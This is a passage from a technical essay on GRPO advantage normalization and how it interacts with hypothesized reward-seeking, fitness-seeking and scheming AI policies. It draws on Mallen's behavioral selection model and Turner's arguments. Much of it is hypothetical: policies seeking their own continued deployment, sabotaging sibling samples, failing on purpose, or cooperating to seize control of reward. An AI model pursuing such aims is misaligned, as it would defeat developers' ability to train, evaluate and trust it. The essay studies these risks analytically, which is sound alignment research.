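In another experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrote slow programs and earned a reward equal to the speedup, or zero if the result was wrong. Copying the program unchanged earned a safe reward of 1. GRPO and RLOO both settled on copying, with mean rewards just below 1. TailRL reached a mean of 2.92, although more of its programs failed. RLOO targets the mean reward directly but reached only about a third of TailRL's, so extra weight on rare successes can help even when only the average matters. The experiment concerns different answers to one prompt rather than the balance between prompts, and its team overlaps with MaxRL's, so the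 result isn't independent confirmation.

### An underestimate alongside an overweight

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that correct answers to hard prompts receive too little advantage. This seems to directly contradict Liu and colleagues, who say that GRPO gives very hard prompts too much weight.

Yang and colleagues define a sample's true advantage as its reward minus the prompt's pass rate, $r-p$. Since $p$ is unknown, training uses the group mean as an estimate. This estimate is correct on average over all groups, but groups whose rewards are all equal produce no update, and Yang and colleagues consider only the rest. On a hard prompt, the excluded groups are mostly those with no successes, so the mean of the remaining groups is too high on average.

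With groups of eight and a pass rate of 0.05, the mean reward in mixed groups averages 0.149, about three times the pass rate. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages compare as follows.

| Answer | True advantage | Average estimate in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Wrong | −0.05 | −0.145 |

On hard prompts, correct answers get too little credit and wrong answers get too much blame. These errors reverse on easy prompts.

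Neither error in the table distorts the average update. A correct answer is never in a group where everything failed, so the selection barely affects it. Its advantage falls short because the group mean includes its own reward, which scales the advantage by a harmless factor of 7/8. A wrong answer's seven siblings all fail 70% of the time, and its advantage is then zero. Including those groups, its average advantage is −0.044, again 7/8 of the true value. Yang and colleagues say explicitly that their theorems concern mixed groups and do not show that the baseline is biased overall.

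Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the underestimate. With the true mean and standard deviation, a correct answer at a pass rate of 0.05 would have an advantage of 4.36. In groups of eight, its advantage averages 2.35, because it can't exceed 2.65 even when it is the only correct answer in the group. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimate is always too low when the pass rate is below $1/G$.

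The findings of Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues are compatible because they compare different things. Liu and colleagues compare a prompt's weight in the average update with its weight in the gradient of expected reward. Yang and colleagues compare one sample's estimated advantage with its true advantage, in groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. GRPO can underestimate a correct answer's advantage and still give its prompt too much weight. At a success rate of 0.05, a correct answer receives an advantage of 2.35 instead of the 4.36 given by the large-group formula, yet the prompt gets 1.3 times the weight of a prompt with a success rate of 0.5, when the two would have equal weight in the gradient of expected reward.

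Yang and colleagues' remedy is to keep a running estimate of the model's success rate across batches and use it to strengthen updates from hard prompts and weaken those from easy ones. They report gains on five mathematics benchmarks when they add it to GRPO and its variants. But the mean-only update already followed the gradient of the pass rate on average, so reweighting it by difficulty changes the objective. The gains are therefore better evidence that favouring hard prompts helps than that the remedy corrects a faulty estimate.

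## What it would mean for a policy to seek reinforcement

The dispute over divisors is about what trainers should want from an update, but some AI safety researchers ask what would happen if the model itself aimed to be reinforced. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research has done the most to develop this idea. He starts from the familiar worry that reinforcement learning will produce a model that pursues reward. If that is plausible, he argues, so is a model that pursues something else close to what training selects for, such as reinforcement of its current action or its own continued use. He calls this family of motivations *fitness-seeking*.

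### Motivations under selection

Mallen reasons from a theory he calls the behavioral selection model. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside the network that helps determine its behavior. The actions a pattern leads to can cause training to strengthen the pattern and developers to deploy a model that contains it. The theory predicts that the patterns whose actions tend to do this are the most likely to influence the deployed model's behavior. This doesn't require foresight, since a habit of rereading the question gains influence if it leads to more correct answers, much as a useful trait spreads through an animal population.

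Mallen predicts a model's motivations by asking which ones would produce the behavior that training selects most strongly, and he finds three main kinds. Suppose training rewards a coding model when its program passes a set of tests. A fitness-seeker passes the tests because it wants reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. A schemer passes them because good scores will get it deployed, which will help it reach its own long-term goal. A *kludge* is a bundle of narrower drives, such as pleasing the user and special-casing the tests, that together produce the same scores.

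All three behave almost identically in training, so we can't distinguish them by their scores. Which one emerges depends on what Mallen calls "implicit priors", such as how easily a network learns each kind of computation. They could behave differently in deployment, where a schemer may find better ways to reach its goal than passing tests.

### From reward to deployment

Several steps separate a correct answer from lasting influence on the deployed model, and Mallen classifies fitness-seekers by the step they aim at. His main types are reward-seekers, return-seekers and influence-seekers. The table also includes two steps in between.

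| Step | In GRPO with a 0/1 checker | What can separate it from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | The checker's verdict on the answer | |
| Return on an action | The same verdict for every token | Rewards at several points, or discounting |
| Advantage | The verdict minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation | The siblings' results |
| Change in probability | How far the update moves the answer | Clipping and the effects of other samples |
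| Influence in deployment | Which patterns drive the deployed model | Later training, evaluations and developers' decisions |

Mallen's reward-seeker seeks high reward on the current episode. Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so it need not match a transcript. If a trainer scores a model's answer and then separately scores its review of that answer, the two are different episodes, so a reward-seeking reviewer has no reason to protect the answer. A return-seeker seeks only the rewards that follow its current action. An influence-seeker seeks to remain in use and would give up reward to do so.

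He proposes an "honest test" that could tell a reward-seeker from an influence-seeker, in which developers truthfully offer the model full control over its own training inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would set its reward to the maximum, even if it knew the developers would then decline to deploy it. An influence-seeker would refuse.

### What the division changes

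With a single reward at the end of an answer and no discounting, a return-seeker and a reward-seeker make the same choices, so training cannot favor either based on behavior. Their choices can differ if the trainer rewards individual actions separately. Reward affects selection only through return, so Mallen expects training to favor the return-seeker in such cases. The same reasoning applies to GRPO, because return affects the update only through the advantage. If maximizing return and maximizing advantage ever required different choices, training should favor a policy that maximized advantage.

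With rewards of 0 and 1, they always rank a success above a failure, because a success has the higher advantage for any given set of sibling results. They can differ only in how much value they place on a success, which matters when improving the chance of success requires giving something up.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a sample's stake (the difference in advantage between succeeding and failing) vary with the prompt's pass rate, so prompts that are interchangeable to a reward-seeking policy may not be interchangeable to a reinforcement-seeking one. Subtracting the mean doesn't create this disagreement, because it leaves the stake the same on every prompt.

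### Why a high advantage may bring little influence

Clipping weakens the link between advantage and selection. Redwood Research notes that clipping usually keeps an action's probability from changing by more than about 20% in one training step. An advantage of 2.65 may therefore change a token's probability no more than an advantage of 1 would, if both are large enough to reach the limit. A policy that took big risks for extremely high returns would gain less influence than one that aimed directly at influence. Mallen adds that training might equally produce a policy that still pursues return but stops pursuing increases beyond a certain point.

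Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, so its importance depends on how many updates the trainer makes with each batch. When it does take effect, it removes some of the extra weight that dividing by the standard deviation gives to rare results.

How often a pattern appears also affects how much it is reinforced. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggests that, early in training, a higher starting probability can outweigh a higher advantage, so an action can gain probability even if another earns more reward. Similarly, in groups of eight, a habit that appears in all four successes of an evenly split group and in none of the failures receives more total advantage than one that appears only in the lone success on a hard prompt.

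### Doing better than the siblings

In an appendix, Mallen lists *zero-sum reward seekers*, which want their reward to be high relative to that of other trajectories (complete attempts) on the same input. Of his types, this is the closest to a policy that pursues its GRPO advantage, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each trajectory's reward. He notes that GRPO would select for a trajectory that found a way to lower the others' rewards. With an ordinary checker, one trajectory normally can't affect another's score, so a zero-sum seeker gets ahead by answering correctly and prefers the same answers as a reward-seeker.

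An experiment with the mean-only rule shows what can happen when rewards do depend on the siblings. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, the language model Kimi K2.6 played a game against copies of itself. If both players cooperate, each earns 1 point, and if both defect, they earn nothing. If only one defects, it earns 2 points and the other loses 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by its average result against the other 15.

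If 90% of a large group cooperates, a cooperator averages 0.8 points and a defector 1.8, while the group mean is 0.9. Training therefore makes defection more likely, even though everyone would score more if all cooperated than if all defected. The average reward fell during training, which converged after 70 steps. The researchers explain in the comments that reinforcing raw scores would push the model in the same direction on average, but with more noise, so subtracting the mean was not the cause.

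After training, Kimi was also 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory of rational choice. Under that theory, an agent judges a choice only by what it causes and treats its copies' choices as fixed. The experiment doesn't show that Kimi came to care about beating its copies, because training would strengthen any pattern that led to defection, whatever goal was behind it. The researchers think it very unlikely that production models will be trained on games this close to the prisoner's dilemma.

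### Three possible targets

"Reinforcement" could refer to at least three quantities, and a policy that pursued one might ignore the others. The table compares them for samples in a group of eight, with advantages divided by the group's standard deviation.

| Sample | Signed advantage | Positive reinforcement only | Average advantage of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only success | 2.65 | 2.65 | 0 |
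| One of seven failures | −0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| One of seven successes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| The only failure | −2.65 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that pursues its *signed advantage* seeks updates that make its current answer more likely and tries to avoid updates that make it less likely. It therefore values success at the full stake, even if all the answer's siblings succeed and success only avoids a penalty.

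A policy that pursues *positive reinforcement only* ignores penalties. For this policy, a success is worth 2.65 if every other attempt in the group fails and zero if they all succeed. This preference for rare successes comes from subtracting the mean, so the policy would differ from a reward-seeker even without dividing by the standard deviation.

The behavioral selection model gives some reason to expect the signed target instead. Training penalizes some answers as well as reinforcing others, so a pattern that ignored penalties would keep producing answers that training makes less likely.

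The *average advantage of the whole policy* is not a workable target. Advantages sum to zero in every group, with or without division by the standard deviation, so the average is zero whatever the policy does. Aiming for a higher average therefore wouldn't favor one prompt over another, or even success over failure.

Which target applies depends partly on how the policy reasons about its siblings. They are samples from the same model answering the same prompt, so the policy's decision to work harder is evidence that they will too. If it assumes they will always make the same choice it does, its expected advantage is zero whatever it chooses. It can expect to gain from effort only if it treats their results as at least partly independent of its own choice, as causal decision theory does by treating them as fixed. According to the Kimi researchers, Mallen has argued that reward-seeking models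 trained in settings like theirs are likely to reason this way. If so, the signed advantage of a single sample is a more realistic target than the policy's average.

### How plausible such an aim is

In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen calls his analysis "inherently speculative" and says much of it might be wrong. He defends it by noting that research on controlling untrusted AI systems also began with speculation, about schemers. He considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all. Inoculation prompting might prevent them. In this technique, the training prompt explicitly tells the model to exploit flaws in the scoring, so a model that merely follows instructions can score as well as a fitness-seeker.

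The main argument for expecting fitness-seeking is that it is simple. One goal covers every task, so training strengthens it in more situations than it would a narrower drive. Regularization, which pushes networks towards simpler solutions, may also favor it. A schemer also has to reason that it should pursue fitness only while this serves its long-term goal. If training never uses that exception, the circuitry for it might atrophy, leaving a fitness-seeker.

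A commenter on Mallen's essay questioned how much a fitness-seeking goal simplifies what the network has to learn. If the goal only adds the instruction to do well on evaluations, the network could learn that instruction directly, perhaps more simply than it could learn a general goal and derive the instruction from it. The argument would be stronger if the goal also helped the model work out how to do well. The commenter called the objection incomplete, but the gap is real, because Mallen doesn't show that the goal removes more complexity than it adds.

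There is a similar dispute about whether training produces models that search internally for good actions. The paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that training favors compressed policies, and that a general search procedure is one way to compress a policy. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* restates that argument and disputes its conclusion.

Mallen's point about atrophy also counts against reinforcement-seeking that would respond to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. To pursue its signed advantage, a policy would need to estimate how the other samples in its group will do. With a 0/1 checker, that estimate never changes which answer the policy should prefer, and in groups of eight it changes the value of success by a factor of at most 1.5. Circuitry with so little effect on behavior might atrophy too, leaving ordinary reward-seeking.

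One possible reply is that the policy need not calculate anything. Redwood Research says that a return-seeker can cache most of its reasoning and need only act as if it wanted return. That makes the aim easier to learn, but a fitness-seeker harder to distinguish from a kludge of useful habits. Mallen himself finds return-seeking somewhat less plausible when each action is a single token, because that leaves little room for computation.

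*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. That extent can vary with the input, so a model may reason about graders on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. By a similar standard, a reinforcement-seeking model would also have to represent how the update from a response depends on the other responses in its group, and it might do so only on tasks that resemble its training.

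Even if training produced such an aim, it might not last. Mallen expects real models to have mixed motives and thinks much of the danger comes from models that are only partly fitness-seeking. He has also said that the behavioral selection model leaves out how a model's motives might change as it reflects on them, and that this could be the dominant influence. Redwood Research describes a model that wants high reward but learns in deployment that no one is computing it. The model might act as if it were still in training, fall back on other drives, or settle on a new goal that could not have been predicted from its behavior in training.

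## How a reinforcement-seeking policy would divide its effort

Suppose training did produce a policy that pursued reinforcement. It would work hardest on hard prompts, where GRPO gives a success its largest advantage, only if it ignored penalties. The analysis below is derived from the published formulas for GRPO's advantages, but it is not itself a published result and has not been tested experimentally. It assumes a checker that returns 1 or 0 and a policy that knows its pass rate on each prompt.

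### A price on effort

Let $e$ be the effort that goes into one sample, such as extra reasoning tokens or a second check of the answer. Effort raises the sample's pass rate $p(e)$ and has a cost $c(e)$, measured in the units of whatever the policy pursues. With rewards of 0 and 1, expected reward is the pass rate, so a reward-seeking policy maximizes $p(e) - c(e)$. It stops when one more unit of effort would add as much to the cost as to the pass rate:

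$$p'(e) = c'(e)$$

This policy may still put more effort into some prompts than others, because effort may raise the pass rate more on those prompts. But it values a one-percentage-point gain in pass rate equally on every prompt.

Now take a policy that pursues its signed advantage, which counts penalties as well as positive reinforcement. Suppose for the moment that it treats its siblings' results as fixed, with $s$ of them successful. As before, $b_s$ is its advantage if it succeeds and $a_s$ its advantage if it fails. Its expected advantage is

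$$p(e)\,b_s + \big(1-p(e)\big)\,a_s = a_s + (b_s - a_s)\,p(e)$$

Effort can't change $a_s$, so the policy stops when

$$(b_s - a_s)\,p'(e) = c'(e)$$

The two conditions differ only in the stake, $b_s - a_s$, which multiplies the gain in pass rate. A policy has no access to the results of the other responses in its group while it is answering, so in practice it would have to use the average stake for that prompt.

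Under the mean-only rule, the stake in a group of eight is 7/8 on every prompt. Compared with a stake of 1, this slightly reduces the return on effort everywhere. A policy that put slightly more weight on reinforcement would offset the reduction and divide its effort exactly as it would with a stake of 1. Only the ratio of stakes between prompts matters, because the overall level depends on how much weight the policy gives a unit of advantage relative to a unit of effort, which the formulas don't specify.

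If effort had no downside, the ratios wouldn't matter either, and dividing by the standard deviation wouldn't change how a policy allocates its effort. Both policies would keep working until more effort stopped helping, however much reinforcement was at stake.

### Long shots and near-certainties

The table gives the stake for each number of successful siblings in a group of eight, and how often that number occurs on a hard, an even and an easy prompt.

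| Successful siblings out of 7 | Stake | Frequency at $p=0.05$ | Frequency at $p=0.5$ | Frequency at $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 70% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 2.11 | 26% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 4% | 16% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 1.77 | 0.4% | 27% | almost 0 |
| 4 | 1.77 | almost 0 | 27% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 1.87 | almost 0 | 16% | 4% |
| 6 | 2.11 | almost 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 7 | 2.65 | almost 0 | 1% | 70% |

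All seven siblings usually fail on the hard prompt and usually succeed on the easy one, so the stake is usually at its maximum on both. It averages 2.47 on each, against 1.86 on the even prompt. A policy that pursues its signed advantage therefore gains as much from an extra percentage point of success probability on the hard prompt as on the easy one, and gains less from it on the even prompt.

These averages are also the weights in the implicit objective that Davis and Recht derived, so the policy's incentives match the objective that training already follows. The policy would therefore prefer to give extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, which trainers may regard as a bias.

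The preference is mild in groups of eight, because raising the success rate by one percentage point on one prompt is worth at most 1.43 times as much as on another. This ratio has no such limit in very large groups.

The policy's preferences would change with a different divisor. If the divisor were a batch-wide standard deviation, the policy would divide its effort in almost the same way as a reward-seeking policy. Under MaxRL, it would favour hard prompts without also favouring easy ones.

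### When the siblings work harder too

The stake on a prompt depends on how often the siblings succeed, and that depends on how hard they work. Because they come from the same policy, they should settle on the same effort. A level of effort is self-consistent if a sample can't gain by changing its own effort while its siblings keep to that level. Writing $w_G(p)$ for the average stake, this requires

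$$w_G\big(p(e)\big)\,p'(e) = c'(e)$$

A policy that maximized GRPO's implicit objective minus a penalty for effort would satisfy the same equation. Gao and colleagues prove a related result for the mean-only rule. They treat the samples in a group as players, each with a payoff equal to its reward relative to the others', and show that training stops changing the policy where the conditions for an equilibrium of that game hold.

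With division by the standard deviation, more effort from a sample's siblings reduces the benefit of its own effort on hard prompts and increases it on easy ones. Suppose effort raises the siblings' pass rate on a hard prompt from 0.05 to 0.2. In a group of eight, the average stake falls from 2.47 to 2.11, so extra effort on any one sample brings less benefit. On an easy prompt, raising the siblings' pass rate from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the stake from 2.11 to 2.47. As the siblings become more reliable, a failure is more likely to be the only one in its group, so a sample gains more from checking its work.

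In large groups, this feedback on easy prompts can be strong enough to produce two stable outcomes. Take a prompt that the policy passes 80% of the time without extra effort. Suppose the pass rate rises linearly with effort, and the penalty for effort grows as its square. Suppose also that a stake of 1 would justify enough effort to gain 3 percentage points. In groups of 64, the samples can settle at a pass rate of about 0.9, where the stake of roughly 3.3 justifies a gain of about 10 points. They can also settle at a pass rate of 1, because when every sibling succeeds, the stake is 7.94, which would justify a gain of 24 points, more than the 20 needed to remove all failures. In groups of eight, the stake never gets high enough to sustain a pass rate of 1.

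### Two prompts and two kinds of effort

How much these incentives change behavior depends on how effort affects the pass rate. The comparison here is between a hard prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 and an even one with a rate of 0.5, where both rates include the effect of the siblings' effort.

The simplest assumption is that each unit of effort adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success on either prompt, with a penalty that grows as the square of effort. The marginal penalty is then proportional to effort, so the optimal effort is proportional to the stake. A reward-seeking policy puts the same effort into both prompts. A policy that pursues its signed advantage puts 1.33 times as much effort into the hard prompt as into the even one in groups of eight, and 2.29 times as much in very large groups. For example, if it used 1,000 extra tokens on the even prompt, it would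 use about 1,330 on the hard one in groups of eight and 2,290 in very large groups.

Assuming a constant rate overstates the gains on hard prompts, though. A little more thought may make answers fairly reliable on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 but still leave a very hard problem out of reach. An alternative is to assume that each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, or equivalently adds a constant to the log-odds. Effort that raises the odds by half would then raise a pass rate of 0.5 to 0.6, but a pass rate of 0.05 only to 0.073. For small amounts of effort, the gain in pass rate is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 0.0475 at 0.05.

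A unit of effort on the hard prompt is then worth 0.19 times as much to a reward-seeking policy as one on the even prompt. For a policy that pursues its signed advantage, the ratio is 0.25 in groups of eight and 0.44 in very large groups. Both policies now favour the even prompt, but dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap.

| Policy | Constant rate: effort on the hard prompt relative to the even one | Log-odds: value of a unit of effort on the hard prompt relative to the even one |
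|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | 1 | 0.19 |
| Signed advantage, groups of 8 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| Signed advantage, groups of 16 | 1.69 | 0.32 |
| Signed advantage, very large groups | 2.29 | 0.44 |

Because stakes are symmetric, every figure would be the same for an easy prompt with a pass rate of 0.95.

The log-odds model is mathematically the same as the prompts in Bay and Yearick's simulation, where a single parameter sets the log-odds of success, except that here effort, rather than training, changes the log-odds. Their calculations show why the effect is so much weaker in groups of eight. At that size, the average update on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 is only 54% of its large-group value, compared with 93% at a pass rate of 0.5. Applying those percentages to the large-group ratio of 0.44 gives 0.25.

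There is little reason to think either model of effort is true, but the comparison between policies doesn't depend on which one we use. Suppose an extra unit of effort is equally burdensome on either prompt. A reward-seeking policy puts that unit into the hard prompt only if doing so would raise its success rate by more percentage points than on the other prompt. A policy that pursues its signed advantage chooses the hard prompt if the gain there is at least 75% as large in groups of eight, or 44% as large in very large groups. The two policies therefore disagree only when the gain on the hard prompt is between that threshold and 100% of the gain on the other, and in groups of eight there may be few such prompts.

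### Reinforcement without penalties

If a policy pursues only positive reinforcement, the value of a success is its advantage and the value of a failure is zero. The table gives the average advantage of a success, with and without division by the standard deviation.

| Pass rate | Divided, very large groups | Divided, groups of 8 | Mean-only, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.36 | 2.35 | 0.83 |
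| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

If each unit of effort adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate, with the same quadratic penalty on effort, this policy spends 19 times as much effort on the hard prompt as on the easy one, which matches the intuition that it would prefer hard prompts.

The factor of 19 is the same in all three columns before rounding. It equals $(1-p)/p$ for the hard prompt and comes entirely from subtracting the mean. The division changes how the hard and easy prompts compare with the even one. The hard prompt is worth 1.9 times as much as the even prompt under the mean-only rule, 2.5 times as much with the division in groups of eight, and 4.4 times as much in very large groups. The easy prompt also gains, from 0.10 times the even prompt's value to 0.13 in groups of eight and 0.23 in very large groups. So the division adds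 weight at both ends of the difficulty scale for this policy too, but the added weight at the easy end is too small to offset the reduction from subtracting the mean.

If effort shifts the log-odds of success, this policy still gains more from working on the even prompt. A unit of effort on the hard prompt is worth 0.48 times as much as one on the even prompt in groups of eight, and 0.83 times as much in very large groups. Values that favor hard prompts therefore don't necessarily lead the policy to work more on them.

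The large-group values match the prompt weights of Skew-R, the modified rule that multiplies each GRPO advantage by the group's failure rate. A policy that ignored penalties under ordinary GRPO would thus give prompts the same relative priority as Skew-R does.

### Rivals or copies

A policy that tried to maximize its average advantage over the whole group would make no effort if effort carried any penalty, because that average is always zero.

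A sample that pursues only its own advantage can reach the same conclusion if it assumes the other seven are copies that will put in the same effort. Their results may still differ by chance, but equal effort gives all eight the same pass rate, so each one's expected advantage is zero, whether that rate is 0.05 or 0.5.

Davis and Recht can hold the siblings fixed because the model draws each answer independently. But if the parameters determine how hard the policy works on this kind of prompt, one sample's effort is evidence about the others' even though it has no influence on them. The policy should ignore that evidence under causal decision theory but count it under evidential decision theory, which judges a choice by what one should expect on learning of it.

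Intermediate cases have a simple answer. Let $F(p,q)$ be the expected advantage of a sample with pass rate $p$ whose siblings have pass rate $q$. Since $F(p,p)=0$ at every pass rate, raising $p$ and $q$ together changes nothing. A small rise in the siblings' pass rate must therefore cost the sample exactly as much as an equal rise in its own would gain. If the sample expects its siblings' pass rate to rise by a fraction $\rho$ of its own gain, the value of a small gain is

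$$(1-\rho)\,w_G(p)$$

A policy that expects its siblings to match half its gains values effort half as much as one that treats their results as fixed. If the matched fraction $\rho$ is the same on every prompt, the relative value of effort on different prompts doesn't change. The choice of decision theory then affects how much effort the policy makes, but not which prompts get the most. The exception is $\rho = 1$, where it makes no effort on any prompt. None of this applies to a reward-seeking policy, because its siblings' results don't affect its reward.

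Lowering the pass rate of the other samples in its group by a percentage point increases a sample's expected reinforcement as much as raising its own pass rate by a point, with or without dividing by the standard deviation. A reinforcement-seeking policy therefore has a motive for sabotage that a reward-seeking policy lacks. A sample can't act on this motive with an ordinary checker, but it might be able to if several samples shared files or a server during training.

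Gao and colleagues compare GRPO to a tournament, which helps explain how it can produce good answers even though the advantages in each group sum to zero. Each sample is rewarded for beating the others in its group. When one sample's answer can't change another's reward, a sample can get ahead only by earning more reward itself, so under the mean-only rule the competition leaves the training objective unchanged. If samples are treated as contestants who prefer less effort, the competition leaves them worse off, because when all eight work harder, each still has an expected advantage of zero. They would do better to agree to coast, but any sample that broke the agreement would gain the full stake on every percentage point it added to its chance of success.

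Mallen discusses this kind of agreement in a footnote to Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers, where he considers whether the separate actions within an episode would cooperate to seize control of the reward and then share it. In theory, he writes, reinforcement learning selects for agents that follow causal decision theory, and such agents wouldn't return help they had already received. He doubts that this would prevent cooperation, because an agent in full control of the reward could share it with its helpers and give up almost nothing, and even a slight regard for them might be enough to make it do so.

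An agreement among sibling samples to make little effort looks more fragile. They can't communicate, and none can reward the others afterwards. Training also works against the agreement, because samples that break it succeed more often and receive higher advantages, which reinforces whatever made them try harder.

Oesterheld, Skalse and colleagues proved a related theorem about agents that learn how valuable each action is in settings where the outcome can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. Such an agent can converge to a policy only if every action it takes is the best one given that policy. Universal coasting fails this condition whenever one sample could gain by working while the others coast. The theorem doesn't cover GRPO, which adjusts the policy directly and doesn't learn action values, but it does make treating siblings as fixed the more natural assumption.

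Under the copies assumption, a policy that also ignores penalties would sometimes do better by failing on purpose. Its expected positive reinforcement is its pass rate times the average advantage of a success. In very large groups this equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which Bay and Yearick identify as the size of the prompt's update, and it is highest when half the samples fail. The policy would therefore try to raise its pass rate to 0.5 on hard prompts and lower it to 0.5 on easy ones. In groups of eight, lowering its pass rate from 0.95 to 0.5 would raise its expected positive reinforcement from 0.12 to 0.46. Removing the division wouldn't help, because the mean-only rule creates the same incentive. However, the incentive to fail requires both the copies assumption and a policy that ignores penalties, and both are doubtful.

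### Where the cost comes from

A language model answers each prompt in a separate sample, so it can't save tokens on an easy problem to use on a hard one, the way a student can save time in an exam. Any trade-off has to come from a penalty on effort within each sample, and the kind of penalty strongly affects the trade-off.

Extra effort can reduce the chance of success. A long answer may hit the length limit before it is finished, or the model may abandon a correct solution. $p(e)$ already includes these effects. If effort has no other drawbacks, a reward-seeking policy and one that pursues its signed advantage both stop at the effort that maximizes the pass rate, and dividing by the standard deviation makes no difference.

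Trainers also subtract length penalties from the reward. GRPO then divides the penalty by the same standard deviation as the reward for success. In a very large group with mean reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a single sample hardly affects either quantity, and its expected advantage is

$$\frac{p(e) - c(e) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The effort that maximizes this also maximizes $p(e) - c(e)$, so the policy makes the same choice as a reward-seeking one on every prompt. The preference for very hard and very easy prompts disappears because the division increases the penalty for effort and the value of success by the same factor.

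In small groups, a length penalty can even reverse the preference. When all eight samples fail, or all succeed, their rewards differ only by the length penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges those differences to the usual scale of advantages. Suppose the other seven samples' length penalties have a standard deviation of 0.01, and extra effort would add 0.01 to one sample's penalty. A reward-seeking policy would make that effort if it raised the chance of success by more than one percentage point.

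By a rough calculation for groups of eight, a policy that pursues its signed advantage needs very different gains in pass rate to justify extra effort on different prompts. On the even prompt, where the group almost always contains both successes and failures, a gain of slightly more than one point is enough. On the hard prompt, all eight samples usually fail, and the extra length then lowers the advantage by almost 0.9, so the effort is worthwhile only if it raises the pass rate by nearly 20 points. On the easy prompt, it is never worthwhile, since even certain success would add only 5 points.

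These thresholds depend on how much the siblings' lengths vary. If their length penalties had a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold on the hard prompt would fall to about 5 points, which is still well above the threshold for a reward-seeking policy. A developer who saw a model give up quickly on its hardest prompts might take this as evidence against reinforcement-seeking, even though the length penalty could have caused the model to give up.

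The policy would therefore put extra effort into both the easiest and the hardest problems, as derived above, only if something discouraged effort by an amount that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't rescale. A length penalty that the trainer adds after computing the advantages would do this if the policy treated the penalty as fixed. So would a preference for brevity from earlier training that the model weighed against reinforcement.

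## How the division selects habits in a policy that seeks nothing

A policy that pursued its signed advantage would work harder wherever success changed that advantage most. Training can produce a similar pattern in a policy that pursues nothing, because each update strengthens whatever the model was doing when it succeeded. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for this view of reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

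### Reward as a cause, not a goal

Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the AI later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason to expect this, because training has never strengthened a habit of acting to get button presses. He suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds like something an agent must want, with "cognition-updater".

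Training selects policies that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce policies that seek reward. He compares it to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness. He adds that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours seeking reward.

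The argument covers policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts a reply by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The clearest cases are algorithms that plan ahead using a model of their environment, which GRPO doesn't do.

Two of Turner's own caveats matter more for language models. The first is that in a broad curriculum, training on mazes and training on sonnets each strengthen their own narrow habits, while thoughts about reward could gain strength from both. The second is that he had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model's pretraining data already includes text about rewards and graders, so some of its early samples may contain thoughts about how the answer will be scored, and training can strengthen those thoughts as it would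 any other habit.

### The push on a habit

Call a *habit* any pattern that some samples contain and others lack, such as checking the arithmetic or thinking about the grader. Let $h$ be 1 for samples with the habit and 0 for the rest, and let $f$ be the share of samples that have it. Samples with the habit succeed at rate $p_1$ and the others at rate $p_0$. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of the habit, the gradient of a sample's log-probability with respect to that parameter is $h - f$. Under the mean-only rule, the average update to it is, apart from the factor $(G-1)/G$,

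$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-p)(h-f)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}(h,r) = f(1-f)(p_1-p_0)$$

The habit gains strength in proportion to its covariance with reward. With the division, the average update in large groups is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,r)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

In smaller groups, the average stake $w_G(p)$ replaces $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, because the siblings' results are independent of the sample's. These formulas extend Davis and Recht's argument from whole prompts to habits.

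Suppose a habit appears in 10% of samples and adds five percentage points to the success rate. The table shows how strongly each rule reinforces the habit on each prompt, relative to how strongly the same rule reinforces it on the middle prompt.

| Success without and with the habit | Mean-only | Divided, groups of 8 | Divided, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 6% | 1 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 50% and 55% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
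| 94% and 99% | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

The same five-point gain produces the largest push on the hard prompt, but the division also favours the habit on the easy one. The push is smaller on the easy prompt only because the habit is still rare there and the pass rate is 94.5%. If 90% of samples already had the habit, the pass rate would be 98.5%, and the push would exactly equal the one on the hard prompt.

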